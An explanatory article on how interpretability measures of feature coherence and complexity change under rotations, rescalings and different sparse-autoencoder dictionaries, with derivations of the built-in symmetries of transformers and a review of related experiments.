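# How measures of feature coherence and complexity depend on basis, scale and dictionary

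## What do these measures measure, and what is a change of basis?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network is doing internally, in terms that people can check. Researchers split the network's internal states into candidate units of meaning, called features, and score them. A coherence score rates whether a feature stands for one thing. A complexity measure rates how hard a feature is to compute, or how many dimensions, parts or bits it takes to describe. Both kinds of score are usually calculated from lists of numbers recorded inside the network, and those numbers depend on a choice of coordinates. Changing the coordinates changes some of the scores, even when the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

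### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a layer as a matrix multiplication, the addition of a constant vector, and then a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of the result is a neuron, and the numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons therefore turns each input into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the activation space, with one axis per neuron.

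Suppose a two-neuron layer receives four photographs. A small cat produces the activations (1, 0), a large cat (2, 0), a small car (0, 1) and a large car (0, 2). Neuron 1 responds to cats and neuron 2 to cars, so each photograph activates exactly one neuron.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. They think of features as directions in activation space, which may or may not run along an axis. If feature *i* has direction wᵢ and is present to degree xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, and the cat-and-car layer is the special case in which every direction runs along an axis. They call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the directions cannot all be at right angles. Superposition works when only a few features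 are active on any one input, because overlapping features then seldom interfere with each other.

The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but found this unsatisfactory because cat and car seem like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures of features. Rotating the cat and car axes can produce these two mixtures as the new axes.

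When a layer has more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron axis, so researchers have to estimate them. They do this with a dictionary, which is a set of directions, called atoms, whose weighted sums approximate the recorded activation vectors. The weights for one input are its code. The standard tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network whose encoder turns an activation vector into a code and whose decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the atoms with those weights. Training pushes most of the weights in the code to zero. The dictionary usually has several times as many atoms as the layer has neurons.

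Levine asks whether the atoms of an SAE are features that the network uses, or whether the SAE might impose a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe. For this reason, the glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses "feature" for the true but unknown property and "latent" for what the dictionary produces. In common usage, "feature" refers more loosely to a candidate, which may be a neuron, a direction, a subspace or an atom.

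### What the scores are for

A researcher with 100,000 atoms cannot inspect the most activating images for each one, so coherence scores automate the inspection. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces one such measure, the MonoSemanticity score. It is the average similarity between all pairs of images in a test set, as measured by a separate image network, with the most weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. A neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers gets a low score, while an atom that fires only for parrots gets a high one. When people saw the top images of two features and picked the more focused set, they chose the feature with the higher score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% where the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% where they differed by more than 0.8.

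The same experiments show how much the choice of directions matters within a single network. In CLIP, a network that relates images to text, the best original neuron scored 0.01 at every layer examined. The best atom of a common type of SAE, with no more atoms than the layer had neurons, scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) finds no consensus on how to define or measure "one meaning". According to *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), such judgments depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and the level of detail. For example, an atom for birds could count as having one meaning or many, depending on how finely birds are divided into kinds.

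Networks tend to prefer features that are easy to compute, and an easy feature can be a shortcut. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on texture where people rely on shape. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures a feature's complexity by how early in a network it becomes readable. The paper takes 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and tries to predict each feature's value from earlier layers with a linear readout. The complexity score is one minus the average, over the layers, of the information that the readout extracts. Detectors for the colours of grass and sky scored as simple because the readout could find them throughout the network, while detectors for ears and other structured parts scored as complex. Cruder complexity measures are counts,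 such as the number of neurons active on an input or the number of dimensions that the activations fill.

The word "coherence" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In *Gradient Atoms* (2026), an atom's coherence score is the average similarity of the training documents that activate it, where two documents are similar if they would push the network's weights the same way. This is coherence of meaning, as in the parrot example. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead uses the word for similarity between the atoms themselves. Signal processing uses it this way too, defining "mutual coherence" as the largest absolute similarity between any two atoms of a dictionary. A clearer name for this second meaning is atom overlap, which depends only on the atoms' directions, not on the inputs. High overlap is undesirable because low overlap is one of the conditions that can make a code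 uniquely recoverable, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026).

### Turning and stretching the activation space

Now turn the activation space of the cat-and-car layer by 45 degrees, and after that triple the second coordinate.

| Photograph | Original | Rotated by 45° | Rotated, then second coordinate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 2.12) |
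| Large cat | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1.41, 4.24) |
| Small car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 2.12) |
| Large car | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (−1.41, 4.24) |

The rotation alone changes the number of active neurons for every photograph from one to two. The distances between all six pairs of photographs stay the same. For example, the two cats are still 1 apart, and the small cat and the small car are still 1.41 apart. Neuron 1 now measures cat minus car and neuron 2 measures cat plus car, each multiplied by 0.71. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that neurons can respond to several features without any superposition. The feature directions remain at right angles, and reversing the rotation recovers the original activations.

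A complexity measure that counts active neurons per input has doubled. One that counts the dimensions the activations span gives two both times. For a toy coherence score, give a pair of photographs 1 if both show the same kind of thing and 0 otherwise, and average over the pairs that activate a neuron. Before the rotation each neuron has a single pair, two cats or two cars, and scores 1. Afterwards all four photographs activate both neurons, only two of the six pairs match, and both neurons score 1/3. (If only positive values count as activation, neuron 1 keeps its score of 1, because the cars drive it below zero. Small conventions like this make a difference.)

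A rotation is one of five changes worth telling apart. Roughly in order of size:

- A permutation renumbers the neurons.
- A positive rescaling multiplies each axis by a positive number of its own, as if each neuron had its own units.
- A rotation turns the whole space rigidly. Reflections and permutations count as rotations too.
- A similarity transformation is a rotation together with one common rescaling of all directions.
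- An invertible linear map is any linear change that another linear map can undo.

For 1,000 neurons, specifying a positive rescaling takes 1,000 numbers, a rotation takes 499,500, a similarity transformation takes 499,501, and an invertible linear map takes 1,000,000. Each type does not simply include the one before it, since stretching a single axis is a positive rescaling but neither a rotation nor a similarity transformation. But every invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a positive rescaling of the axes and another rotation, if reflections are allowed.

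The table lists what each change preserves. It draws on *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026). "Axes" means that each neuron axis maps onto a neuron axis. "Subspaces" means that lines and planes through the origin stay lines and planes, and that the points in them stay in them. Rank is the number of dimensions that the activations span.

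| Change | Axes | Lengths | Angles | Subspaces | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | yes, reordered | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive rescaling of single axes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rotation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Similarity transformation | no | only their ratios | yes | yes | yes |
| Invertible linear map | no | no | no | yes | yes |

In the tripled column of photographs, unequal stretching has shrunk the right angle between the cat and car directions to 37 degrees. It has also changed the small cat's nearest neighbour. The large cat used to be nearest, at distance 1, but it is now 2.24 away and the small car is only 1.41 away. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that rotations and uniform rescalings preserve the order of distances, while unequal scaling of the axes can change it. The output need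 not change if the next step divides the second coordinate by three and rotates the space back. Whether a real network can do this depends on its architecture.

### Invariant and equivariant

A number m computed from activations H is invariant under a transformation T if m(TH) = m(H). A procedure F that finds an object, such as a direction, is equivariant if F(TH) = T F(H), meaning that transforming the activations transforms the object it finds in the same way. Yao and colleagues ask that any claim about a representation use an equivariant procedure to find the object and assert an invariant property of it.

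Subtracting the average car from the average cat gives (1.5, −1.5) in the original coordinates and (2.12, 0) in the rotated ones. The second vector is the first turned by 45 degrees, so the procedure is equivariant under this rotation. It is also equivariant under any other invertible linear map, because averages and differences are linear. The vector's length is 2.12 in both cases because rotation preserves length, but stretching would generally change it. Picking the neuron that responds most strongly to cats is not equivariant under rotation. This procedure returns neuron 1 in the original coordinates, but after the rotation the two neurons tie, and neither axis is the rotated cat direction. It is still equivariant under a renumbering of the neurons.

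### Three questions under one name

People who say that a measure "depends on the basis" may have any of three situations in mind.

In the mildest case, the feature moves with the coordinates. The cat direction (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and a readout along it still returns 1 and 2 for the cats and 0 for the cars. A coherence score that uses only these values, and judges the similarity of the photographs by some outside standard, cannot change. Stretching can make a direction differ from its readout weights. In the tripled coordinates the cat direction is (0.71, 2.12), but the weights that read off "cat" correctly are (0.71, 0.24). Yao and colleagues give the rule that if the activations change by a matrix A, directions also change by A, while readouts change by the inverse transpose of A. For rotations the two matrices are the same, so it is easy to forget that a direction and its readout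 are different things.

The score can change, however, if the coordinates change and the analyst keeps reading the axes. The toy coherence score fell from 1 to 1/3 because the analyst switched from cat and car to their difference and their sum, and kept the labels "neuron 1" and "neuron 2". The representation of cats stayed the same. Whether this is a fault in the measure depends on whether the original axes had any special standing. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture singles out its axes, and they think that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in that case.

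The analyst can also leave the activations unchanged and choose another dictionary. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), each photograph needs one active atom. With the diagonal atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), it needs two, and the reconstruction is perfect either way. As long as there are only as many atoms as neurons, this is equivalent to the rotation, and the codes contain the same numbers as the rotated activations. Atom overlap is zero for both dictionaries, so it can't be used to detect that the diagonal atoms mix cats with cars.

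Adding a third atom to a dictionary of two changes more than a rotation can. If the dictionary contains cat, car and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the code for a photograph of a small cat on a small car, with activations (1, 1), can use cat and car once each, or 1.41 times the diagonal atom alone. The second code is sparser, so "cat plus car" may be a reasonable atom if such photographs are common. A change of coordinates could not have produced this choice, because rotating or stretching two coordinates still leaves two coordinates. The dictionary can also change without anyone deciding to change it, since Nelson and colleagues note that two training runs of the same SAE on the same data can return different atoms and different codes. A coherence score for an atom can therefore stay the same under rotation and still change when someone retrains the SAE.

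## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's function unchanged?

Tripling one coordinate of the cat-and-car layer leaves the network's function unchanged if the next step divides that coordinate by three. Such a change is possible in a trained network only where the network's weights can both produce the new activations and cancel their effect afterwards. A change of weights that does this for every input, within the same architecture, is a built-in symmetry. The symmetries available depend on the reading point, the place in the network where a researcher records activations. In a single language model, they range from renumbering neurons to applying any invertible matrix.

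### What passes through a nonlinearity

Write z = Wx + b for a layer's weighted sums, its pre-activations, and σ for the function that it applies to each of them. Multiplying the pre-activations by a matrix A is easy: replace W by AW and b by Ab. The next layer then receives σ(Az) instead of σ(z), and it can cancel the change only if some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

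If so, the next layer's weights V become VB⁻¹, the output of the network stays the same, and the activations of the layer change from h to Bh. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all invertible A with this property the intertwiner group of σ. They worked it out for several functions:

- For the identity, meaning no nonlinearity at all, every invertible matrix qualifies.
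- For the sigmoid, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, only permutations qualify.
- For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, A can be any permutation combined with a positive rescaling of single axes.

The sigmoid is restrictive because it levels off. Suppose σ(az) = bσ(z) for all z in a single neuron. If a is positive, both sigmoids approach 1 as z grows, so b must be 1, and then a must be 1 too. If a is negative, the left side approaches 0, so b must be 0, which is not invertible.

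We can prove the ReLU result for two neurons by writing the rows of A as (p, q) and (r, s) and checking a few values of z.

- With z = (−1, 0), ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Az) = ReLU(−p, −r) must be zero as well. Hence p and r are not negative. With z = (0, −1), the same goes for q and s.
- With z = (1, 0), the left side is (p, r) and the right side is the first column of B. The second column works the same way, so B = A.
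- With z = (1, −t) for some positive t, ReLU(z) is (1, 0), and the right side is (p, r) whatever t is. The first entry on the left is ReLU(p − tq), which is smaller than p if p and q are both positive. So p or q must be zero. By the same reasoning, r or s must be zero.

Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one positive entry, and the two entries lie in different columns. So A is a positive rescaling, possibly with a swap. All such matrices work because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for positive a. The argument extends to any number of neurons by taking two columns at a time.

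Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees changes the ReLU outputs in a way that no matrix applied to the original outputs can reproduce. For example, ReLU maps the point (0, −1) to (0, 0). Rotating the point first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU maps to (0.71, 0). A matrix always maps (0, 0) to itself, so none can map it to (0.71, 0).

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the residual stream. Each block of the network computes something from it and adds the result back.

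Attention blocks carry information between tokens. For a token with stream vector x that may draw on a token with stream vector y, an attention head computes a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K y. The dot product qᵀk determines how much weight the second token gets. Nothing nonlinear happens between the weights and the dot product, which leaves a lot of freedom. Multiply the queries by any invertible matrix A and the keys by its inverse transpose, written A⁻ᵀ:

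(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk.

For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (2, 1) have the dot product 4. Doubling the second coordinate of the queries and halving that of the keys gives (1, 4) and (2, 0.5), whose dot product is still 4. The new weights are AW_Q and A⁻ᵀW_K, so the architecture needs no additions. For a head with 128 dimensions, A has 16,384 free entries. The choice of A doesn't affect the residual stream, as Yao and colleagues point out, so it changes a researcher's recordings of keys but not of the stream.

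Many models use rotary position encoding, which removes most of the freedom. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. If R(τ) is the combined turn for two tokens a distance τ apart, the score becomes qᵀR(τ)k. Yao and colleagues derive what is left. If the queries change by A and the keys by A′, the scores survive only if

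AᵀR(τ)A′ = R(τ) for every distance τ.

Setting τ to zero gives A′ = A⁻ᵀ, as before. Substituting this back shows that A⁻ᵀ must commute with every R(τ), meaning that applying it before or after the turn gives the same result. Stretching one axis of a plane before turning the plane is not the same as stretching it afterwards, so only a rotation and a uniform rescaling are allowed within each plane. The change also cannot mix planes that turn at different rates. The head with 128 dimensions has 64 planes with one angle and one scale each, or 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The scales may differ from plane to plane, with the queries shrinking where the keys grow, so the lengths of keys and the angles between them are still not fixed. If a model leaves some coordinates unturned, any invertible change among those coordinates is still allowed.

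Kim (2026) lists further cases in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys to save memory, so the heads in a group must also share one transformation. Values can be transformed by any invertible matrix A, as keys can when there is no position encoding. A head averages the value vectors W_V y of the tokens it attends to and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, so replacing W_V by AW_V and W_O by W_O A⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged, whatever the position encoding.

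These changes of coordinates can affect ordinary engineering decisions, such as which heads to prune. Kim rescaled the heads of ELECTRA, a language model trained on a two-class sentiment task, without changing any prediction, and then pruned heads by the size of their gradients, a common indicator of importance. The rankings before and after rescaling led to different choices for four of the 22 pruned heads. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, the largest gap in 14 such comparisons. A model's units are arbitrary even if nobody has deliberately rescaled it, but the imbalance may be mild in practice. In the eight public models that Kim checked, balancing the paired matrices took factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

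### The residual stream

In most current models, the input to each block is a residual stream vector that a normaliser has scaled to a standard size. The usual normaliser is RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain.

The normaliser's gains stretch the axes unequally, which does not commute with a rotation. But the next operation is a matrix multiplication, so the gains can be folded into that matrix. If W_in is the matrix with which a block reads the stream and g is the vector of gains, replacing W_in with W_in·diag(g) and setting all gains to 1 leaves the function unchanged. The normaliser then only rescales the vector by a factor that depends on its length. Rotation preserves length, so for any rotation Q, normalising Qx gives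 the same vector as normalising x and then applying Q.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this to prove that the whole stream can turn without any effect on the output. In column-vector notation the steps are:

- Replace the embedding matrix E, which writes the first vector for each token, by QE. The stream now starts as Qx.
- Replace each reading matrix W_in by W_in Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity, each block computes what it computed before.
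- Replace each writing matrix W_out, which adds a block's result to the stream, by QW_out, and rotate its bias too. The sum of old stream and new contribution is then Q times the original sum.
- Replace the final matrix U, which turns the last vector into scores for the next token, by UQᵀ.

All blocks have to use the same Q, because the network adds their contributions together. To compress models, Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream so that its directions of least variance lay along single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, uses the same kind of rotation and also folds in the gains first.

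Rescaling the stream also leaves the function unchanged. Multiplying the embedding matrix and every writing matrix and bias by the same positive number c changes the stream from x to cx everywhere. RMSNorm divides out c, so the reading matrices stay the same. This is very slightly inexact in practice, because implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Together with the rotations, these rescalings give all similarity transformations.

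Other invertible matrices do not pass through the normaliser, as *DOTResize* (2025) notes. Suppose we triple the second coordinate of a two-dimensional stream. The normaliser gives the same outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) as before, so a matrix that corrected the change afterwards would have to be the identity. But (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), whose output points in a different direction, and the identity cannot correct that. Unequal stretching is a built-in symmetry after the gains, however, because the vector then goes straight into a matrix. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of W_in leaves the network's function unchanged.

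LayerNorm, an older normaliser, subtracts the average of the coordinates before it divides. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). In two dimensions, LayerNorm reduces the vector (1, 1) to zero, but rotating that vector by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), which LayerNorm does not reduce to zero. Only rotations that keep the all-ones line in place leave the function unchanged. In a stream with 1,000 coordinates, specifying one of these takes only 999 fewer numbers than specifying an arbitrary rotation, so little freedom is lost. In return, the component along the all-ones direction can change freely, because no block uses it.

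Ashkboos and colleagues recover the full set of rotations by moving LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the writing matrices and its gains into the reading matrices. The resulting network computes the same function but uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, so it is strictly a different architecture. A similar problem arises in models that use one matrix for both the embedding and the final scores. If the last normaliser's gains are unequal, folding them in makes the two matrices differ, so the model must store both.

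### The hidden neurons of an MLP

Between attention blocks, a transformer has MLP blocks, each with a hidden layer of neurons. An ordinary MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁x + b), so the intertwiner group of σ gives the allowed coordinate changes for the hidden layer. With ReLU, the neurons can be permuted and rescaled by positive factors. Godfrey and colleagues prove that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers, allows only permutations. The two functions are nearly equal for inputs far from zero, but their difference near zero rules out rescaling. For typical inputs and a large factor λ, the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λz) and λ·GELU(z) is about 0.127λ.

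A gated MLP computes two lists of numbers from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry. In SwiGLU, the version used in Llama-style models, hidden neuron j has the activation s(gⱼ)·uⱼ, where g = W_gate x, u = W_up x, and s is a smooth nonlinear function. Kim shows that multiplying uⱼ by a constant and dividing neuron j's outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as the gate stays fixed. GELU's restriction does not apply to u because u never passes through a nonlinearity.

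The constant can also be negative. Flipping the signs of row j of W_up and the matching column of the outgoing matrix negates every activation of the neuron but leaves the function unchanged. Whether such a neuron responds "positively" to cats is therefore a convention, unlike in a ReLU layer. Mixing two neurons is still impossible, because the sum s(g₁)u₁ + s(g₂)u₂ weights u₁ and u₂ in a proportion that changes with the input, while a single new neuron could only combine them in a fixed proportion.

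| Reading point | Built-in symmetries |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU | permutations and positive rescaling of single axes |
| Hidden layer with sigmoid or GELU | permutations |
| Hidden layer of a SwiGLU MLP, after the multiplication | permutations and rescaling of single axes by any nonzero numbers |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | any invertible matrix for queries, its inverse transpose for keys |
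| Queries and keys, rotary encoding with distinct rates | a rotation and a scale for each plane, with inverse scales for queries and keys |
| Values | any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | similarity transformations |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | similarity transformations of the part with zero average; the all-ones component is free |

### Built-in symmetry and change of description

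At any reading point, a researcher can describe the same network using Dh instead of h and VD⁻¹ instead of the next weights V, for any invertible D, because (VD⁻¹)(Dh) = Vh. This change of description is a built-in symmetry only if the weights before the reading point can be set to produce Dh.

A network's existing weights usually cannot produce rotated activations after a ReLU layer. The rotated cat-and-car layer gives the small car the activations (−0.71, 0.71), but a ReLU layer cannot output a negative number. To get these activations, the network would need an additional linear map between the ReLU and the next weights. Applying an arbitrary invertible matrix before a linear readout would also require an additional map.

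Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes from the identity (VD⁻¹)(Dh) = Vh that representations are defined only up to invertible linear maps. This holds fully for values in an attention head, because the weights on both sides can absorb the change. For the output of a ReLU layer, it holds only for the linear readout, which can compensate for any invertible map. The layer itself cannot always produce the transformed activations. Accordingly, Cain's experiments transform the recorded hidden activations of trained networks and put the inverse into the final classifier.

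This difference affects what we can conclude when a score changes. If a symmetry built into the architecture changes the score, a different setting of the weights computes the same function but gets a different score, and training might have ended there instead. If only a change of description changes the score, the architecture has no such alternative setting, and the score may still reflect how this kind of network computes. That leaves open whether a good measure should ignore changes of description.

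In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) makes the narrower claim that a representation is identifiable only up to rotation and uniform rescaling. Han treats this as exact for a plain MLP and approximate for a transformer, because a transformer has learned gains and weights that several operations share. This considers only the layer that reads the activations. If we also consider the layer that writes them, the opposite is closer to the truth. A residual stream with RMSNorm has exactly these symmetries after the gains are moved into the next weights, while a ReLU layer in an MLP does not allow general rotations.

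A harder case comes from *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026), which studies how language models bring hidden quantities into a form they can report. For each layer, it uses a matrix J that describes how the final residual stream responds, on average, to small changes at that layer. Mazaheri argues that the size of J cannot support any claim, because one can rescale the stream by a different factor at every layer without changing the network's function. Mazaheri tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, using a factor of 1 below layer 20 and 2 from layer 20 on. The model's output scores changed by at most 0.000014, which is rounding error, while the average diagonal entry of J at layer 19 exactly doubled.

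As Mazaheri acknowledges, the rescaled network is not a standard transformer. An ordinary block adds its result to an unchanged copy of the stream. To go from factor 1 to factor 2, the network must also double that copy, and a plain skip connection has no parameter for doing so. Giving each block its own rotation, as Ashkboos and colleagues do for compression, likewise requires an extra matrix on each skip connection. The stream's built-in symmetries do not change the average diagonal of J. A common factor for all layers cancels out, and a shared rotation changes J to QJQᵀ, which has the same diagonal sum. The objection to this quantity therefore relies only on redescribing the network. One could reply that adding the layers' contributions together gives them common units, so comparing sizes across layers makes sense. Mazaheri's argument succeeds only if computing the same function is all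 that matters.

### Two early tests on trained networks

In 2022, Godfrey and colleagues tested their theory on five-layer convolutional networks, in which each channel applies the same small filter all over the image. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes.

In one test, they trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the data), to an accuracy of about 87%. They then multiplied the pre-activations of one layer by a random matrix, either a rotation of the channels or a permutation with positive rescaling. They froze the network up to and including that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. They call the accuracy lost the rotation penalty. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the penalty was significantly smaller for permutation with rescaling than for rotation.

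Later layers can provably compensate exactly for a permutation with rescaling, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary training gets close to this solution. The rotation came before the ReLU, where it changes which values become zero. If the channels had been rotated after the ReLU, the next layer could have undone the rotation exactly, and any penalty would have reflected only how well training found that solution.

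The other test measured how much of the difference between separately trained networks these symmetries alone account for. It used a technique called stitching, in which an image passes through the early layers of one network, then a connecting layer, then the later layers of the other network. Only the connecting layer is trained. Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of networks at their ReLU layers. The networks in each pair had the same architecture but different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 91.3%.

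With an unrestricted linear map between channels, the stitched networks nearly matched the originals. With only permutations and positive rescalings, they lost less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Low-rank maps did worse than permutations with rescaling, despite having more adjustable parameters. With 512 channels, a rank-1 map has 1,023 parameters, while a permutation with rescaling has 512 scales and a choice of order.

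Built-in symmetries account for much of the difference between two training runs, but a clear gap remains. Some of the gap may come from the method, because the connecting layer is trained on the classification task, and a flexible map might improve the features as well as translate them. The rest suggests that the channels of one network are partly mixtures of the other's, which renumbering cannot undo.

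In vision transformers, stitching with permutations and rescalings led to large losses. Godfrey and colleagues had expected this, since the stitches came after blocks that do not end in an activation function. Permuting and rescaling single axes is the wrong set of changes for a residual stream, which can be rotated. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used symmetries that fit the architecture. They aligned pairs of independently trained transformers with one rotation for the whole residual stream, a permutation of the neurons in each MLP and a matching of the attention heads. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two networks' weights. For vision transformers and for GPT-2, an early language model, they found paths on which the error rose little or not at all, which earlier alignments by permutation alone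 had often failed to produce.

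## Which invariances should a measure have?

A measure meant to describe a network's function must ignore at least the built-in symmetries. Researchers disagree about what else it should ignore, and proposals range from nothing more to every reversible change of coordinates. They disagree partly because some want to describe a function, others the usual outcome of training, and others one particular network.

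### What a claim has to state

Yao and colleagues want every claim about a representation to name four things:

- The group is the set of coordinate changes that count as mere redescription. Combining or undoing changes in the set must never lead out of it.
- The object is what the claim is about, such as a displacement with a length, a line through the origin, a readout or a subspace.
- The procedure computes the object from the activations.
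- The predicate is what the claim asserts of the object, for example that two directions are at right angles.

It is easy to be vague about which object is meant. Arditi and colleagues, for example, computed a single vector from a language model's activations to study why the model refuses some requests. In one test they added the vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another they removed the part of the activations that lay along the vector, so only the line it spans mattered. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues point out that they concern different objects. The removal would have worked just as well with a vector twice as long, so its success is not evidence for the length used in the addition.

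The framework has two conditions. The procedure F must be equivariant and the predicate P invariant under every change T in the group, so that

P(F(TH)) = P(T F(H)) = P(F(H)).

Researchers often reuse the object in later analyses, so they need to know how it transforms. This is a stronger requirement than invariance of the final answer alone.

The group must also contain every built-in symmetry at the reading point. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) in an attention head without rotary encoding are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate of all keys and halving that of all queries leaves every attention score unchanged, but the two keys become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. So the right angle was not a property of what the head computes. Restricting the group to rotations does not solve this problem, because the architecture still allows the stretching.

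The first condition is easy to satisfy on its own, because every claim passes if the group contains only the change that does nothing. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it still holds. By this standard, a claim about rank is stronger than one about angles, and a claim about an SAE's reconstruction error, which only rotations preserve, is weaker still. A claim about angles stated only for rotations is valid but weaker than it needs to be, since other changes also preserve angles.

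### Several steps in a row

Most analyses have several steps. If every step is equivariant under one group and the predicate is invariant under it, the whole analysis meets the first condition for that group. If the groups differ between steps, the condition is guaranteed only for the changes that belong to all of them.

Suppose a researcher finds a direction by subtracting averages, compares it with another direction by angle, and uses its length to decide how strongly to steer the model. Subtraction works consistently under every invertible linear map, but only rotations preserve length, so the full procedure is guaranteed to be invariant only to rotations. A procedure can still be invariant to a change that would affect one of its steps alone. For example, adding a constant vector to all activations usually changes the angles between them, but not if an earlier step subtracts the mean.

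SVCCA, a method for comparing two representations, is less invariant than its main step, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds one direction in each representation so that the projections onto them correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. An invertible linear map doesn't change which projections are available, so it can't change the CCA score.

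Before this step, however, SVCCA discards directions in which the activations vary little. It keeps the fewest principal components (the directions of greatest variance) that account for a set share of the variance, 99% in the recommended setting. If a layer has variance 100 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, the first accounts for 99.5% of the total, so SVCCA drops the second. Stretching the second direction tenfold raises its variance to 50, so SVCCA keeps both. CCA receives a different subspace in each case and cannot correct for the difference.

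### Rotations and uniform rescaling

Kornblith et al. (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure of similarity between representations should be invariant to similarity transformations (rotations, reflections, translations and uniform scaling) but not to every invertible linear map. One of their reasons is that rotating the coordinates does not change how gradient descent, the standard training method, proceeds, whereas stretching them unequally does.

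We can see this in a single neuron that reads activations h with weights w and outputs w·h. For each example, gradient descent changes w by some multiple of h. If we rotate the activations to Qh and start from the weights Qw, the output is the same and the weights change by the same multiple of Qh. The updated weights are therefore still Q times those in the original run, and the two runs give the same outputs throughout training.

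Tripling one coordinate of h and dividing the matching weight by three leaves the output unchanged at first. But the gradient for that weight is now three times as large, and each unit of change in the weight has three times the effect, so the neuron learns from that coordinate nine times as fast. Tripling every coordinate speeds up all learning ninefold, which a smaller learning rate can offset.

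If the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers, a rotation also leaves their distribution unchanged. Training on rotated activations then produces the same distribution of training paths. This argument applies to plain gradient descent but not to optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative sizes of directions carry information. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components. These components mostly determine the distances between activations, which are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one picture to another. CCA ignores size, so it cannot distinguish two networks that agree only in their large components from two that agree only in their small ones.

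Their preferred measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives more weight to directions with more variance. Let X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Rotating X changes none of the three terms. Multiplying X by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c².

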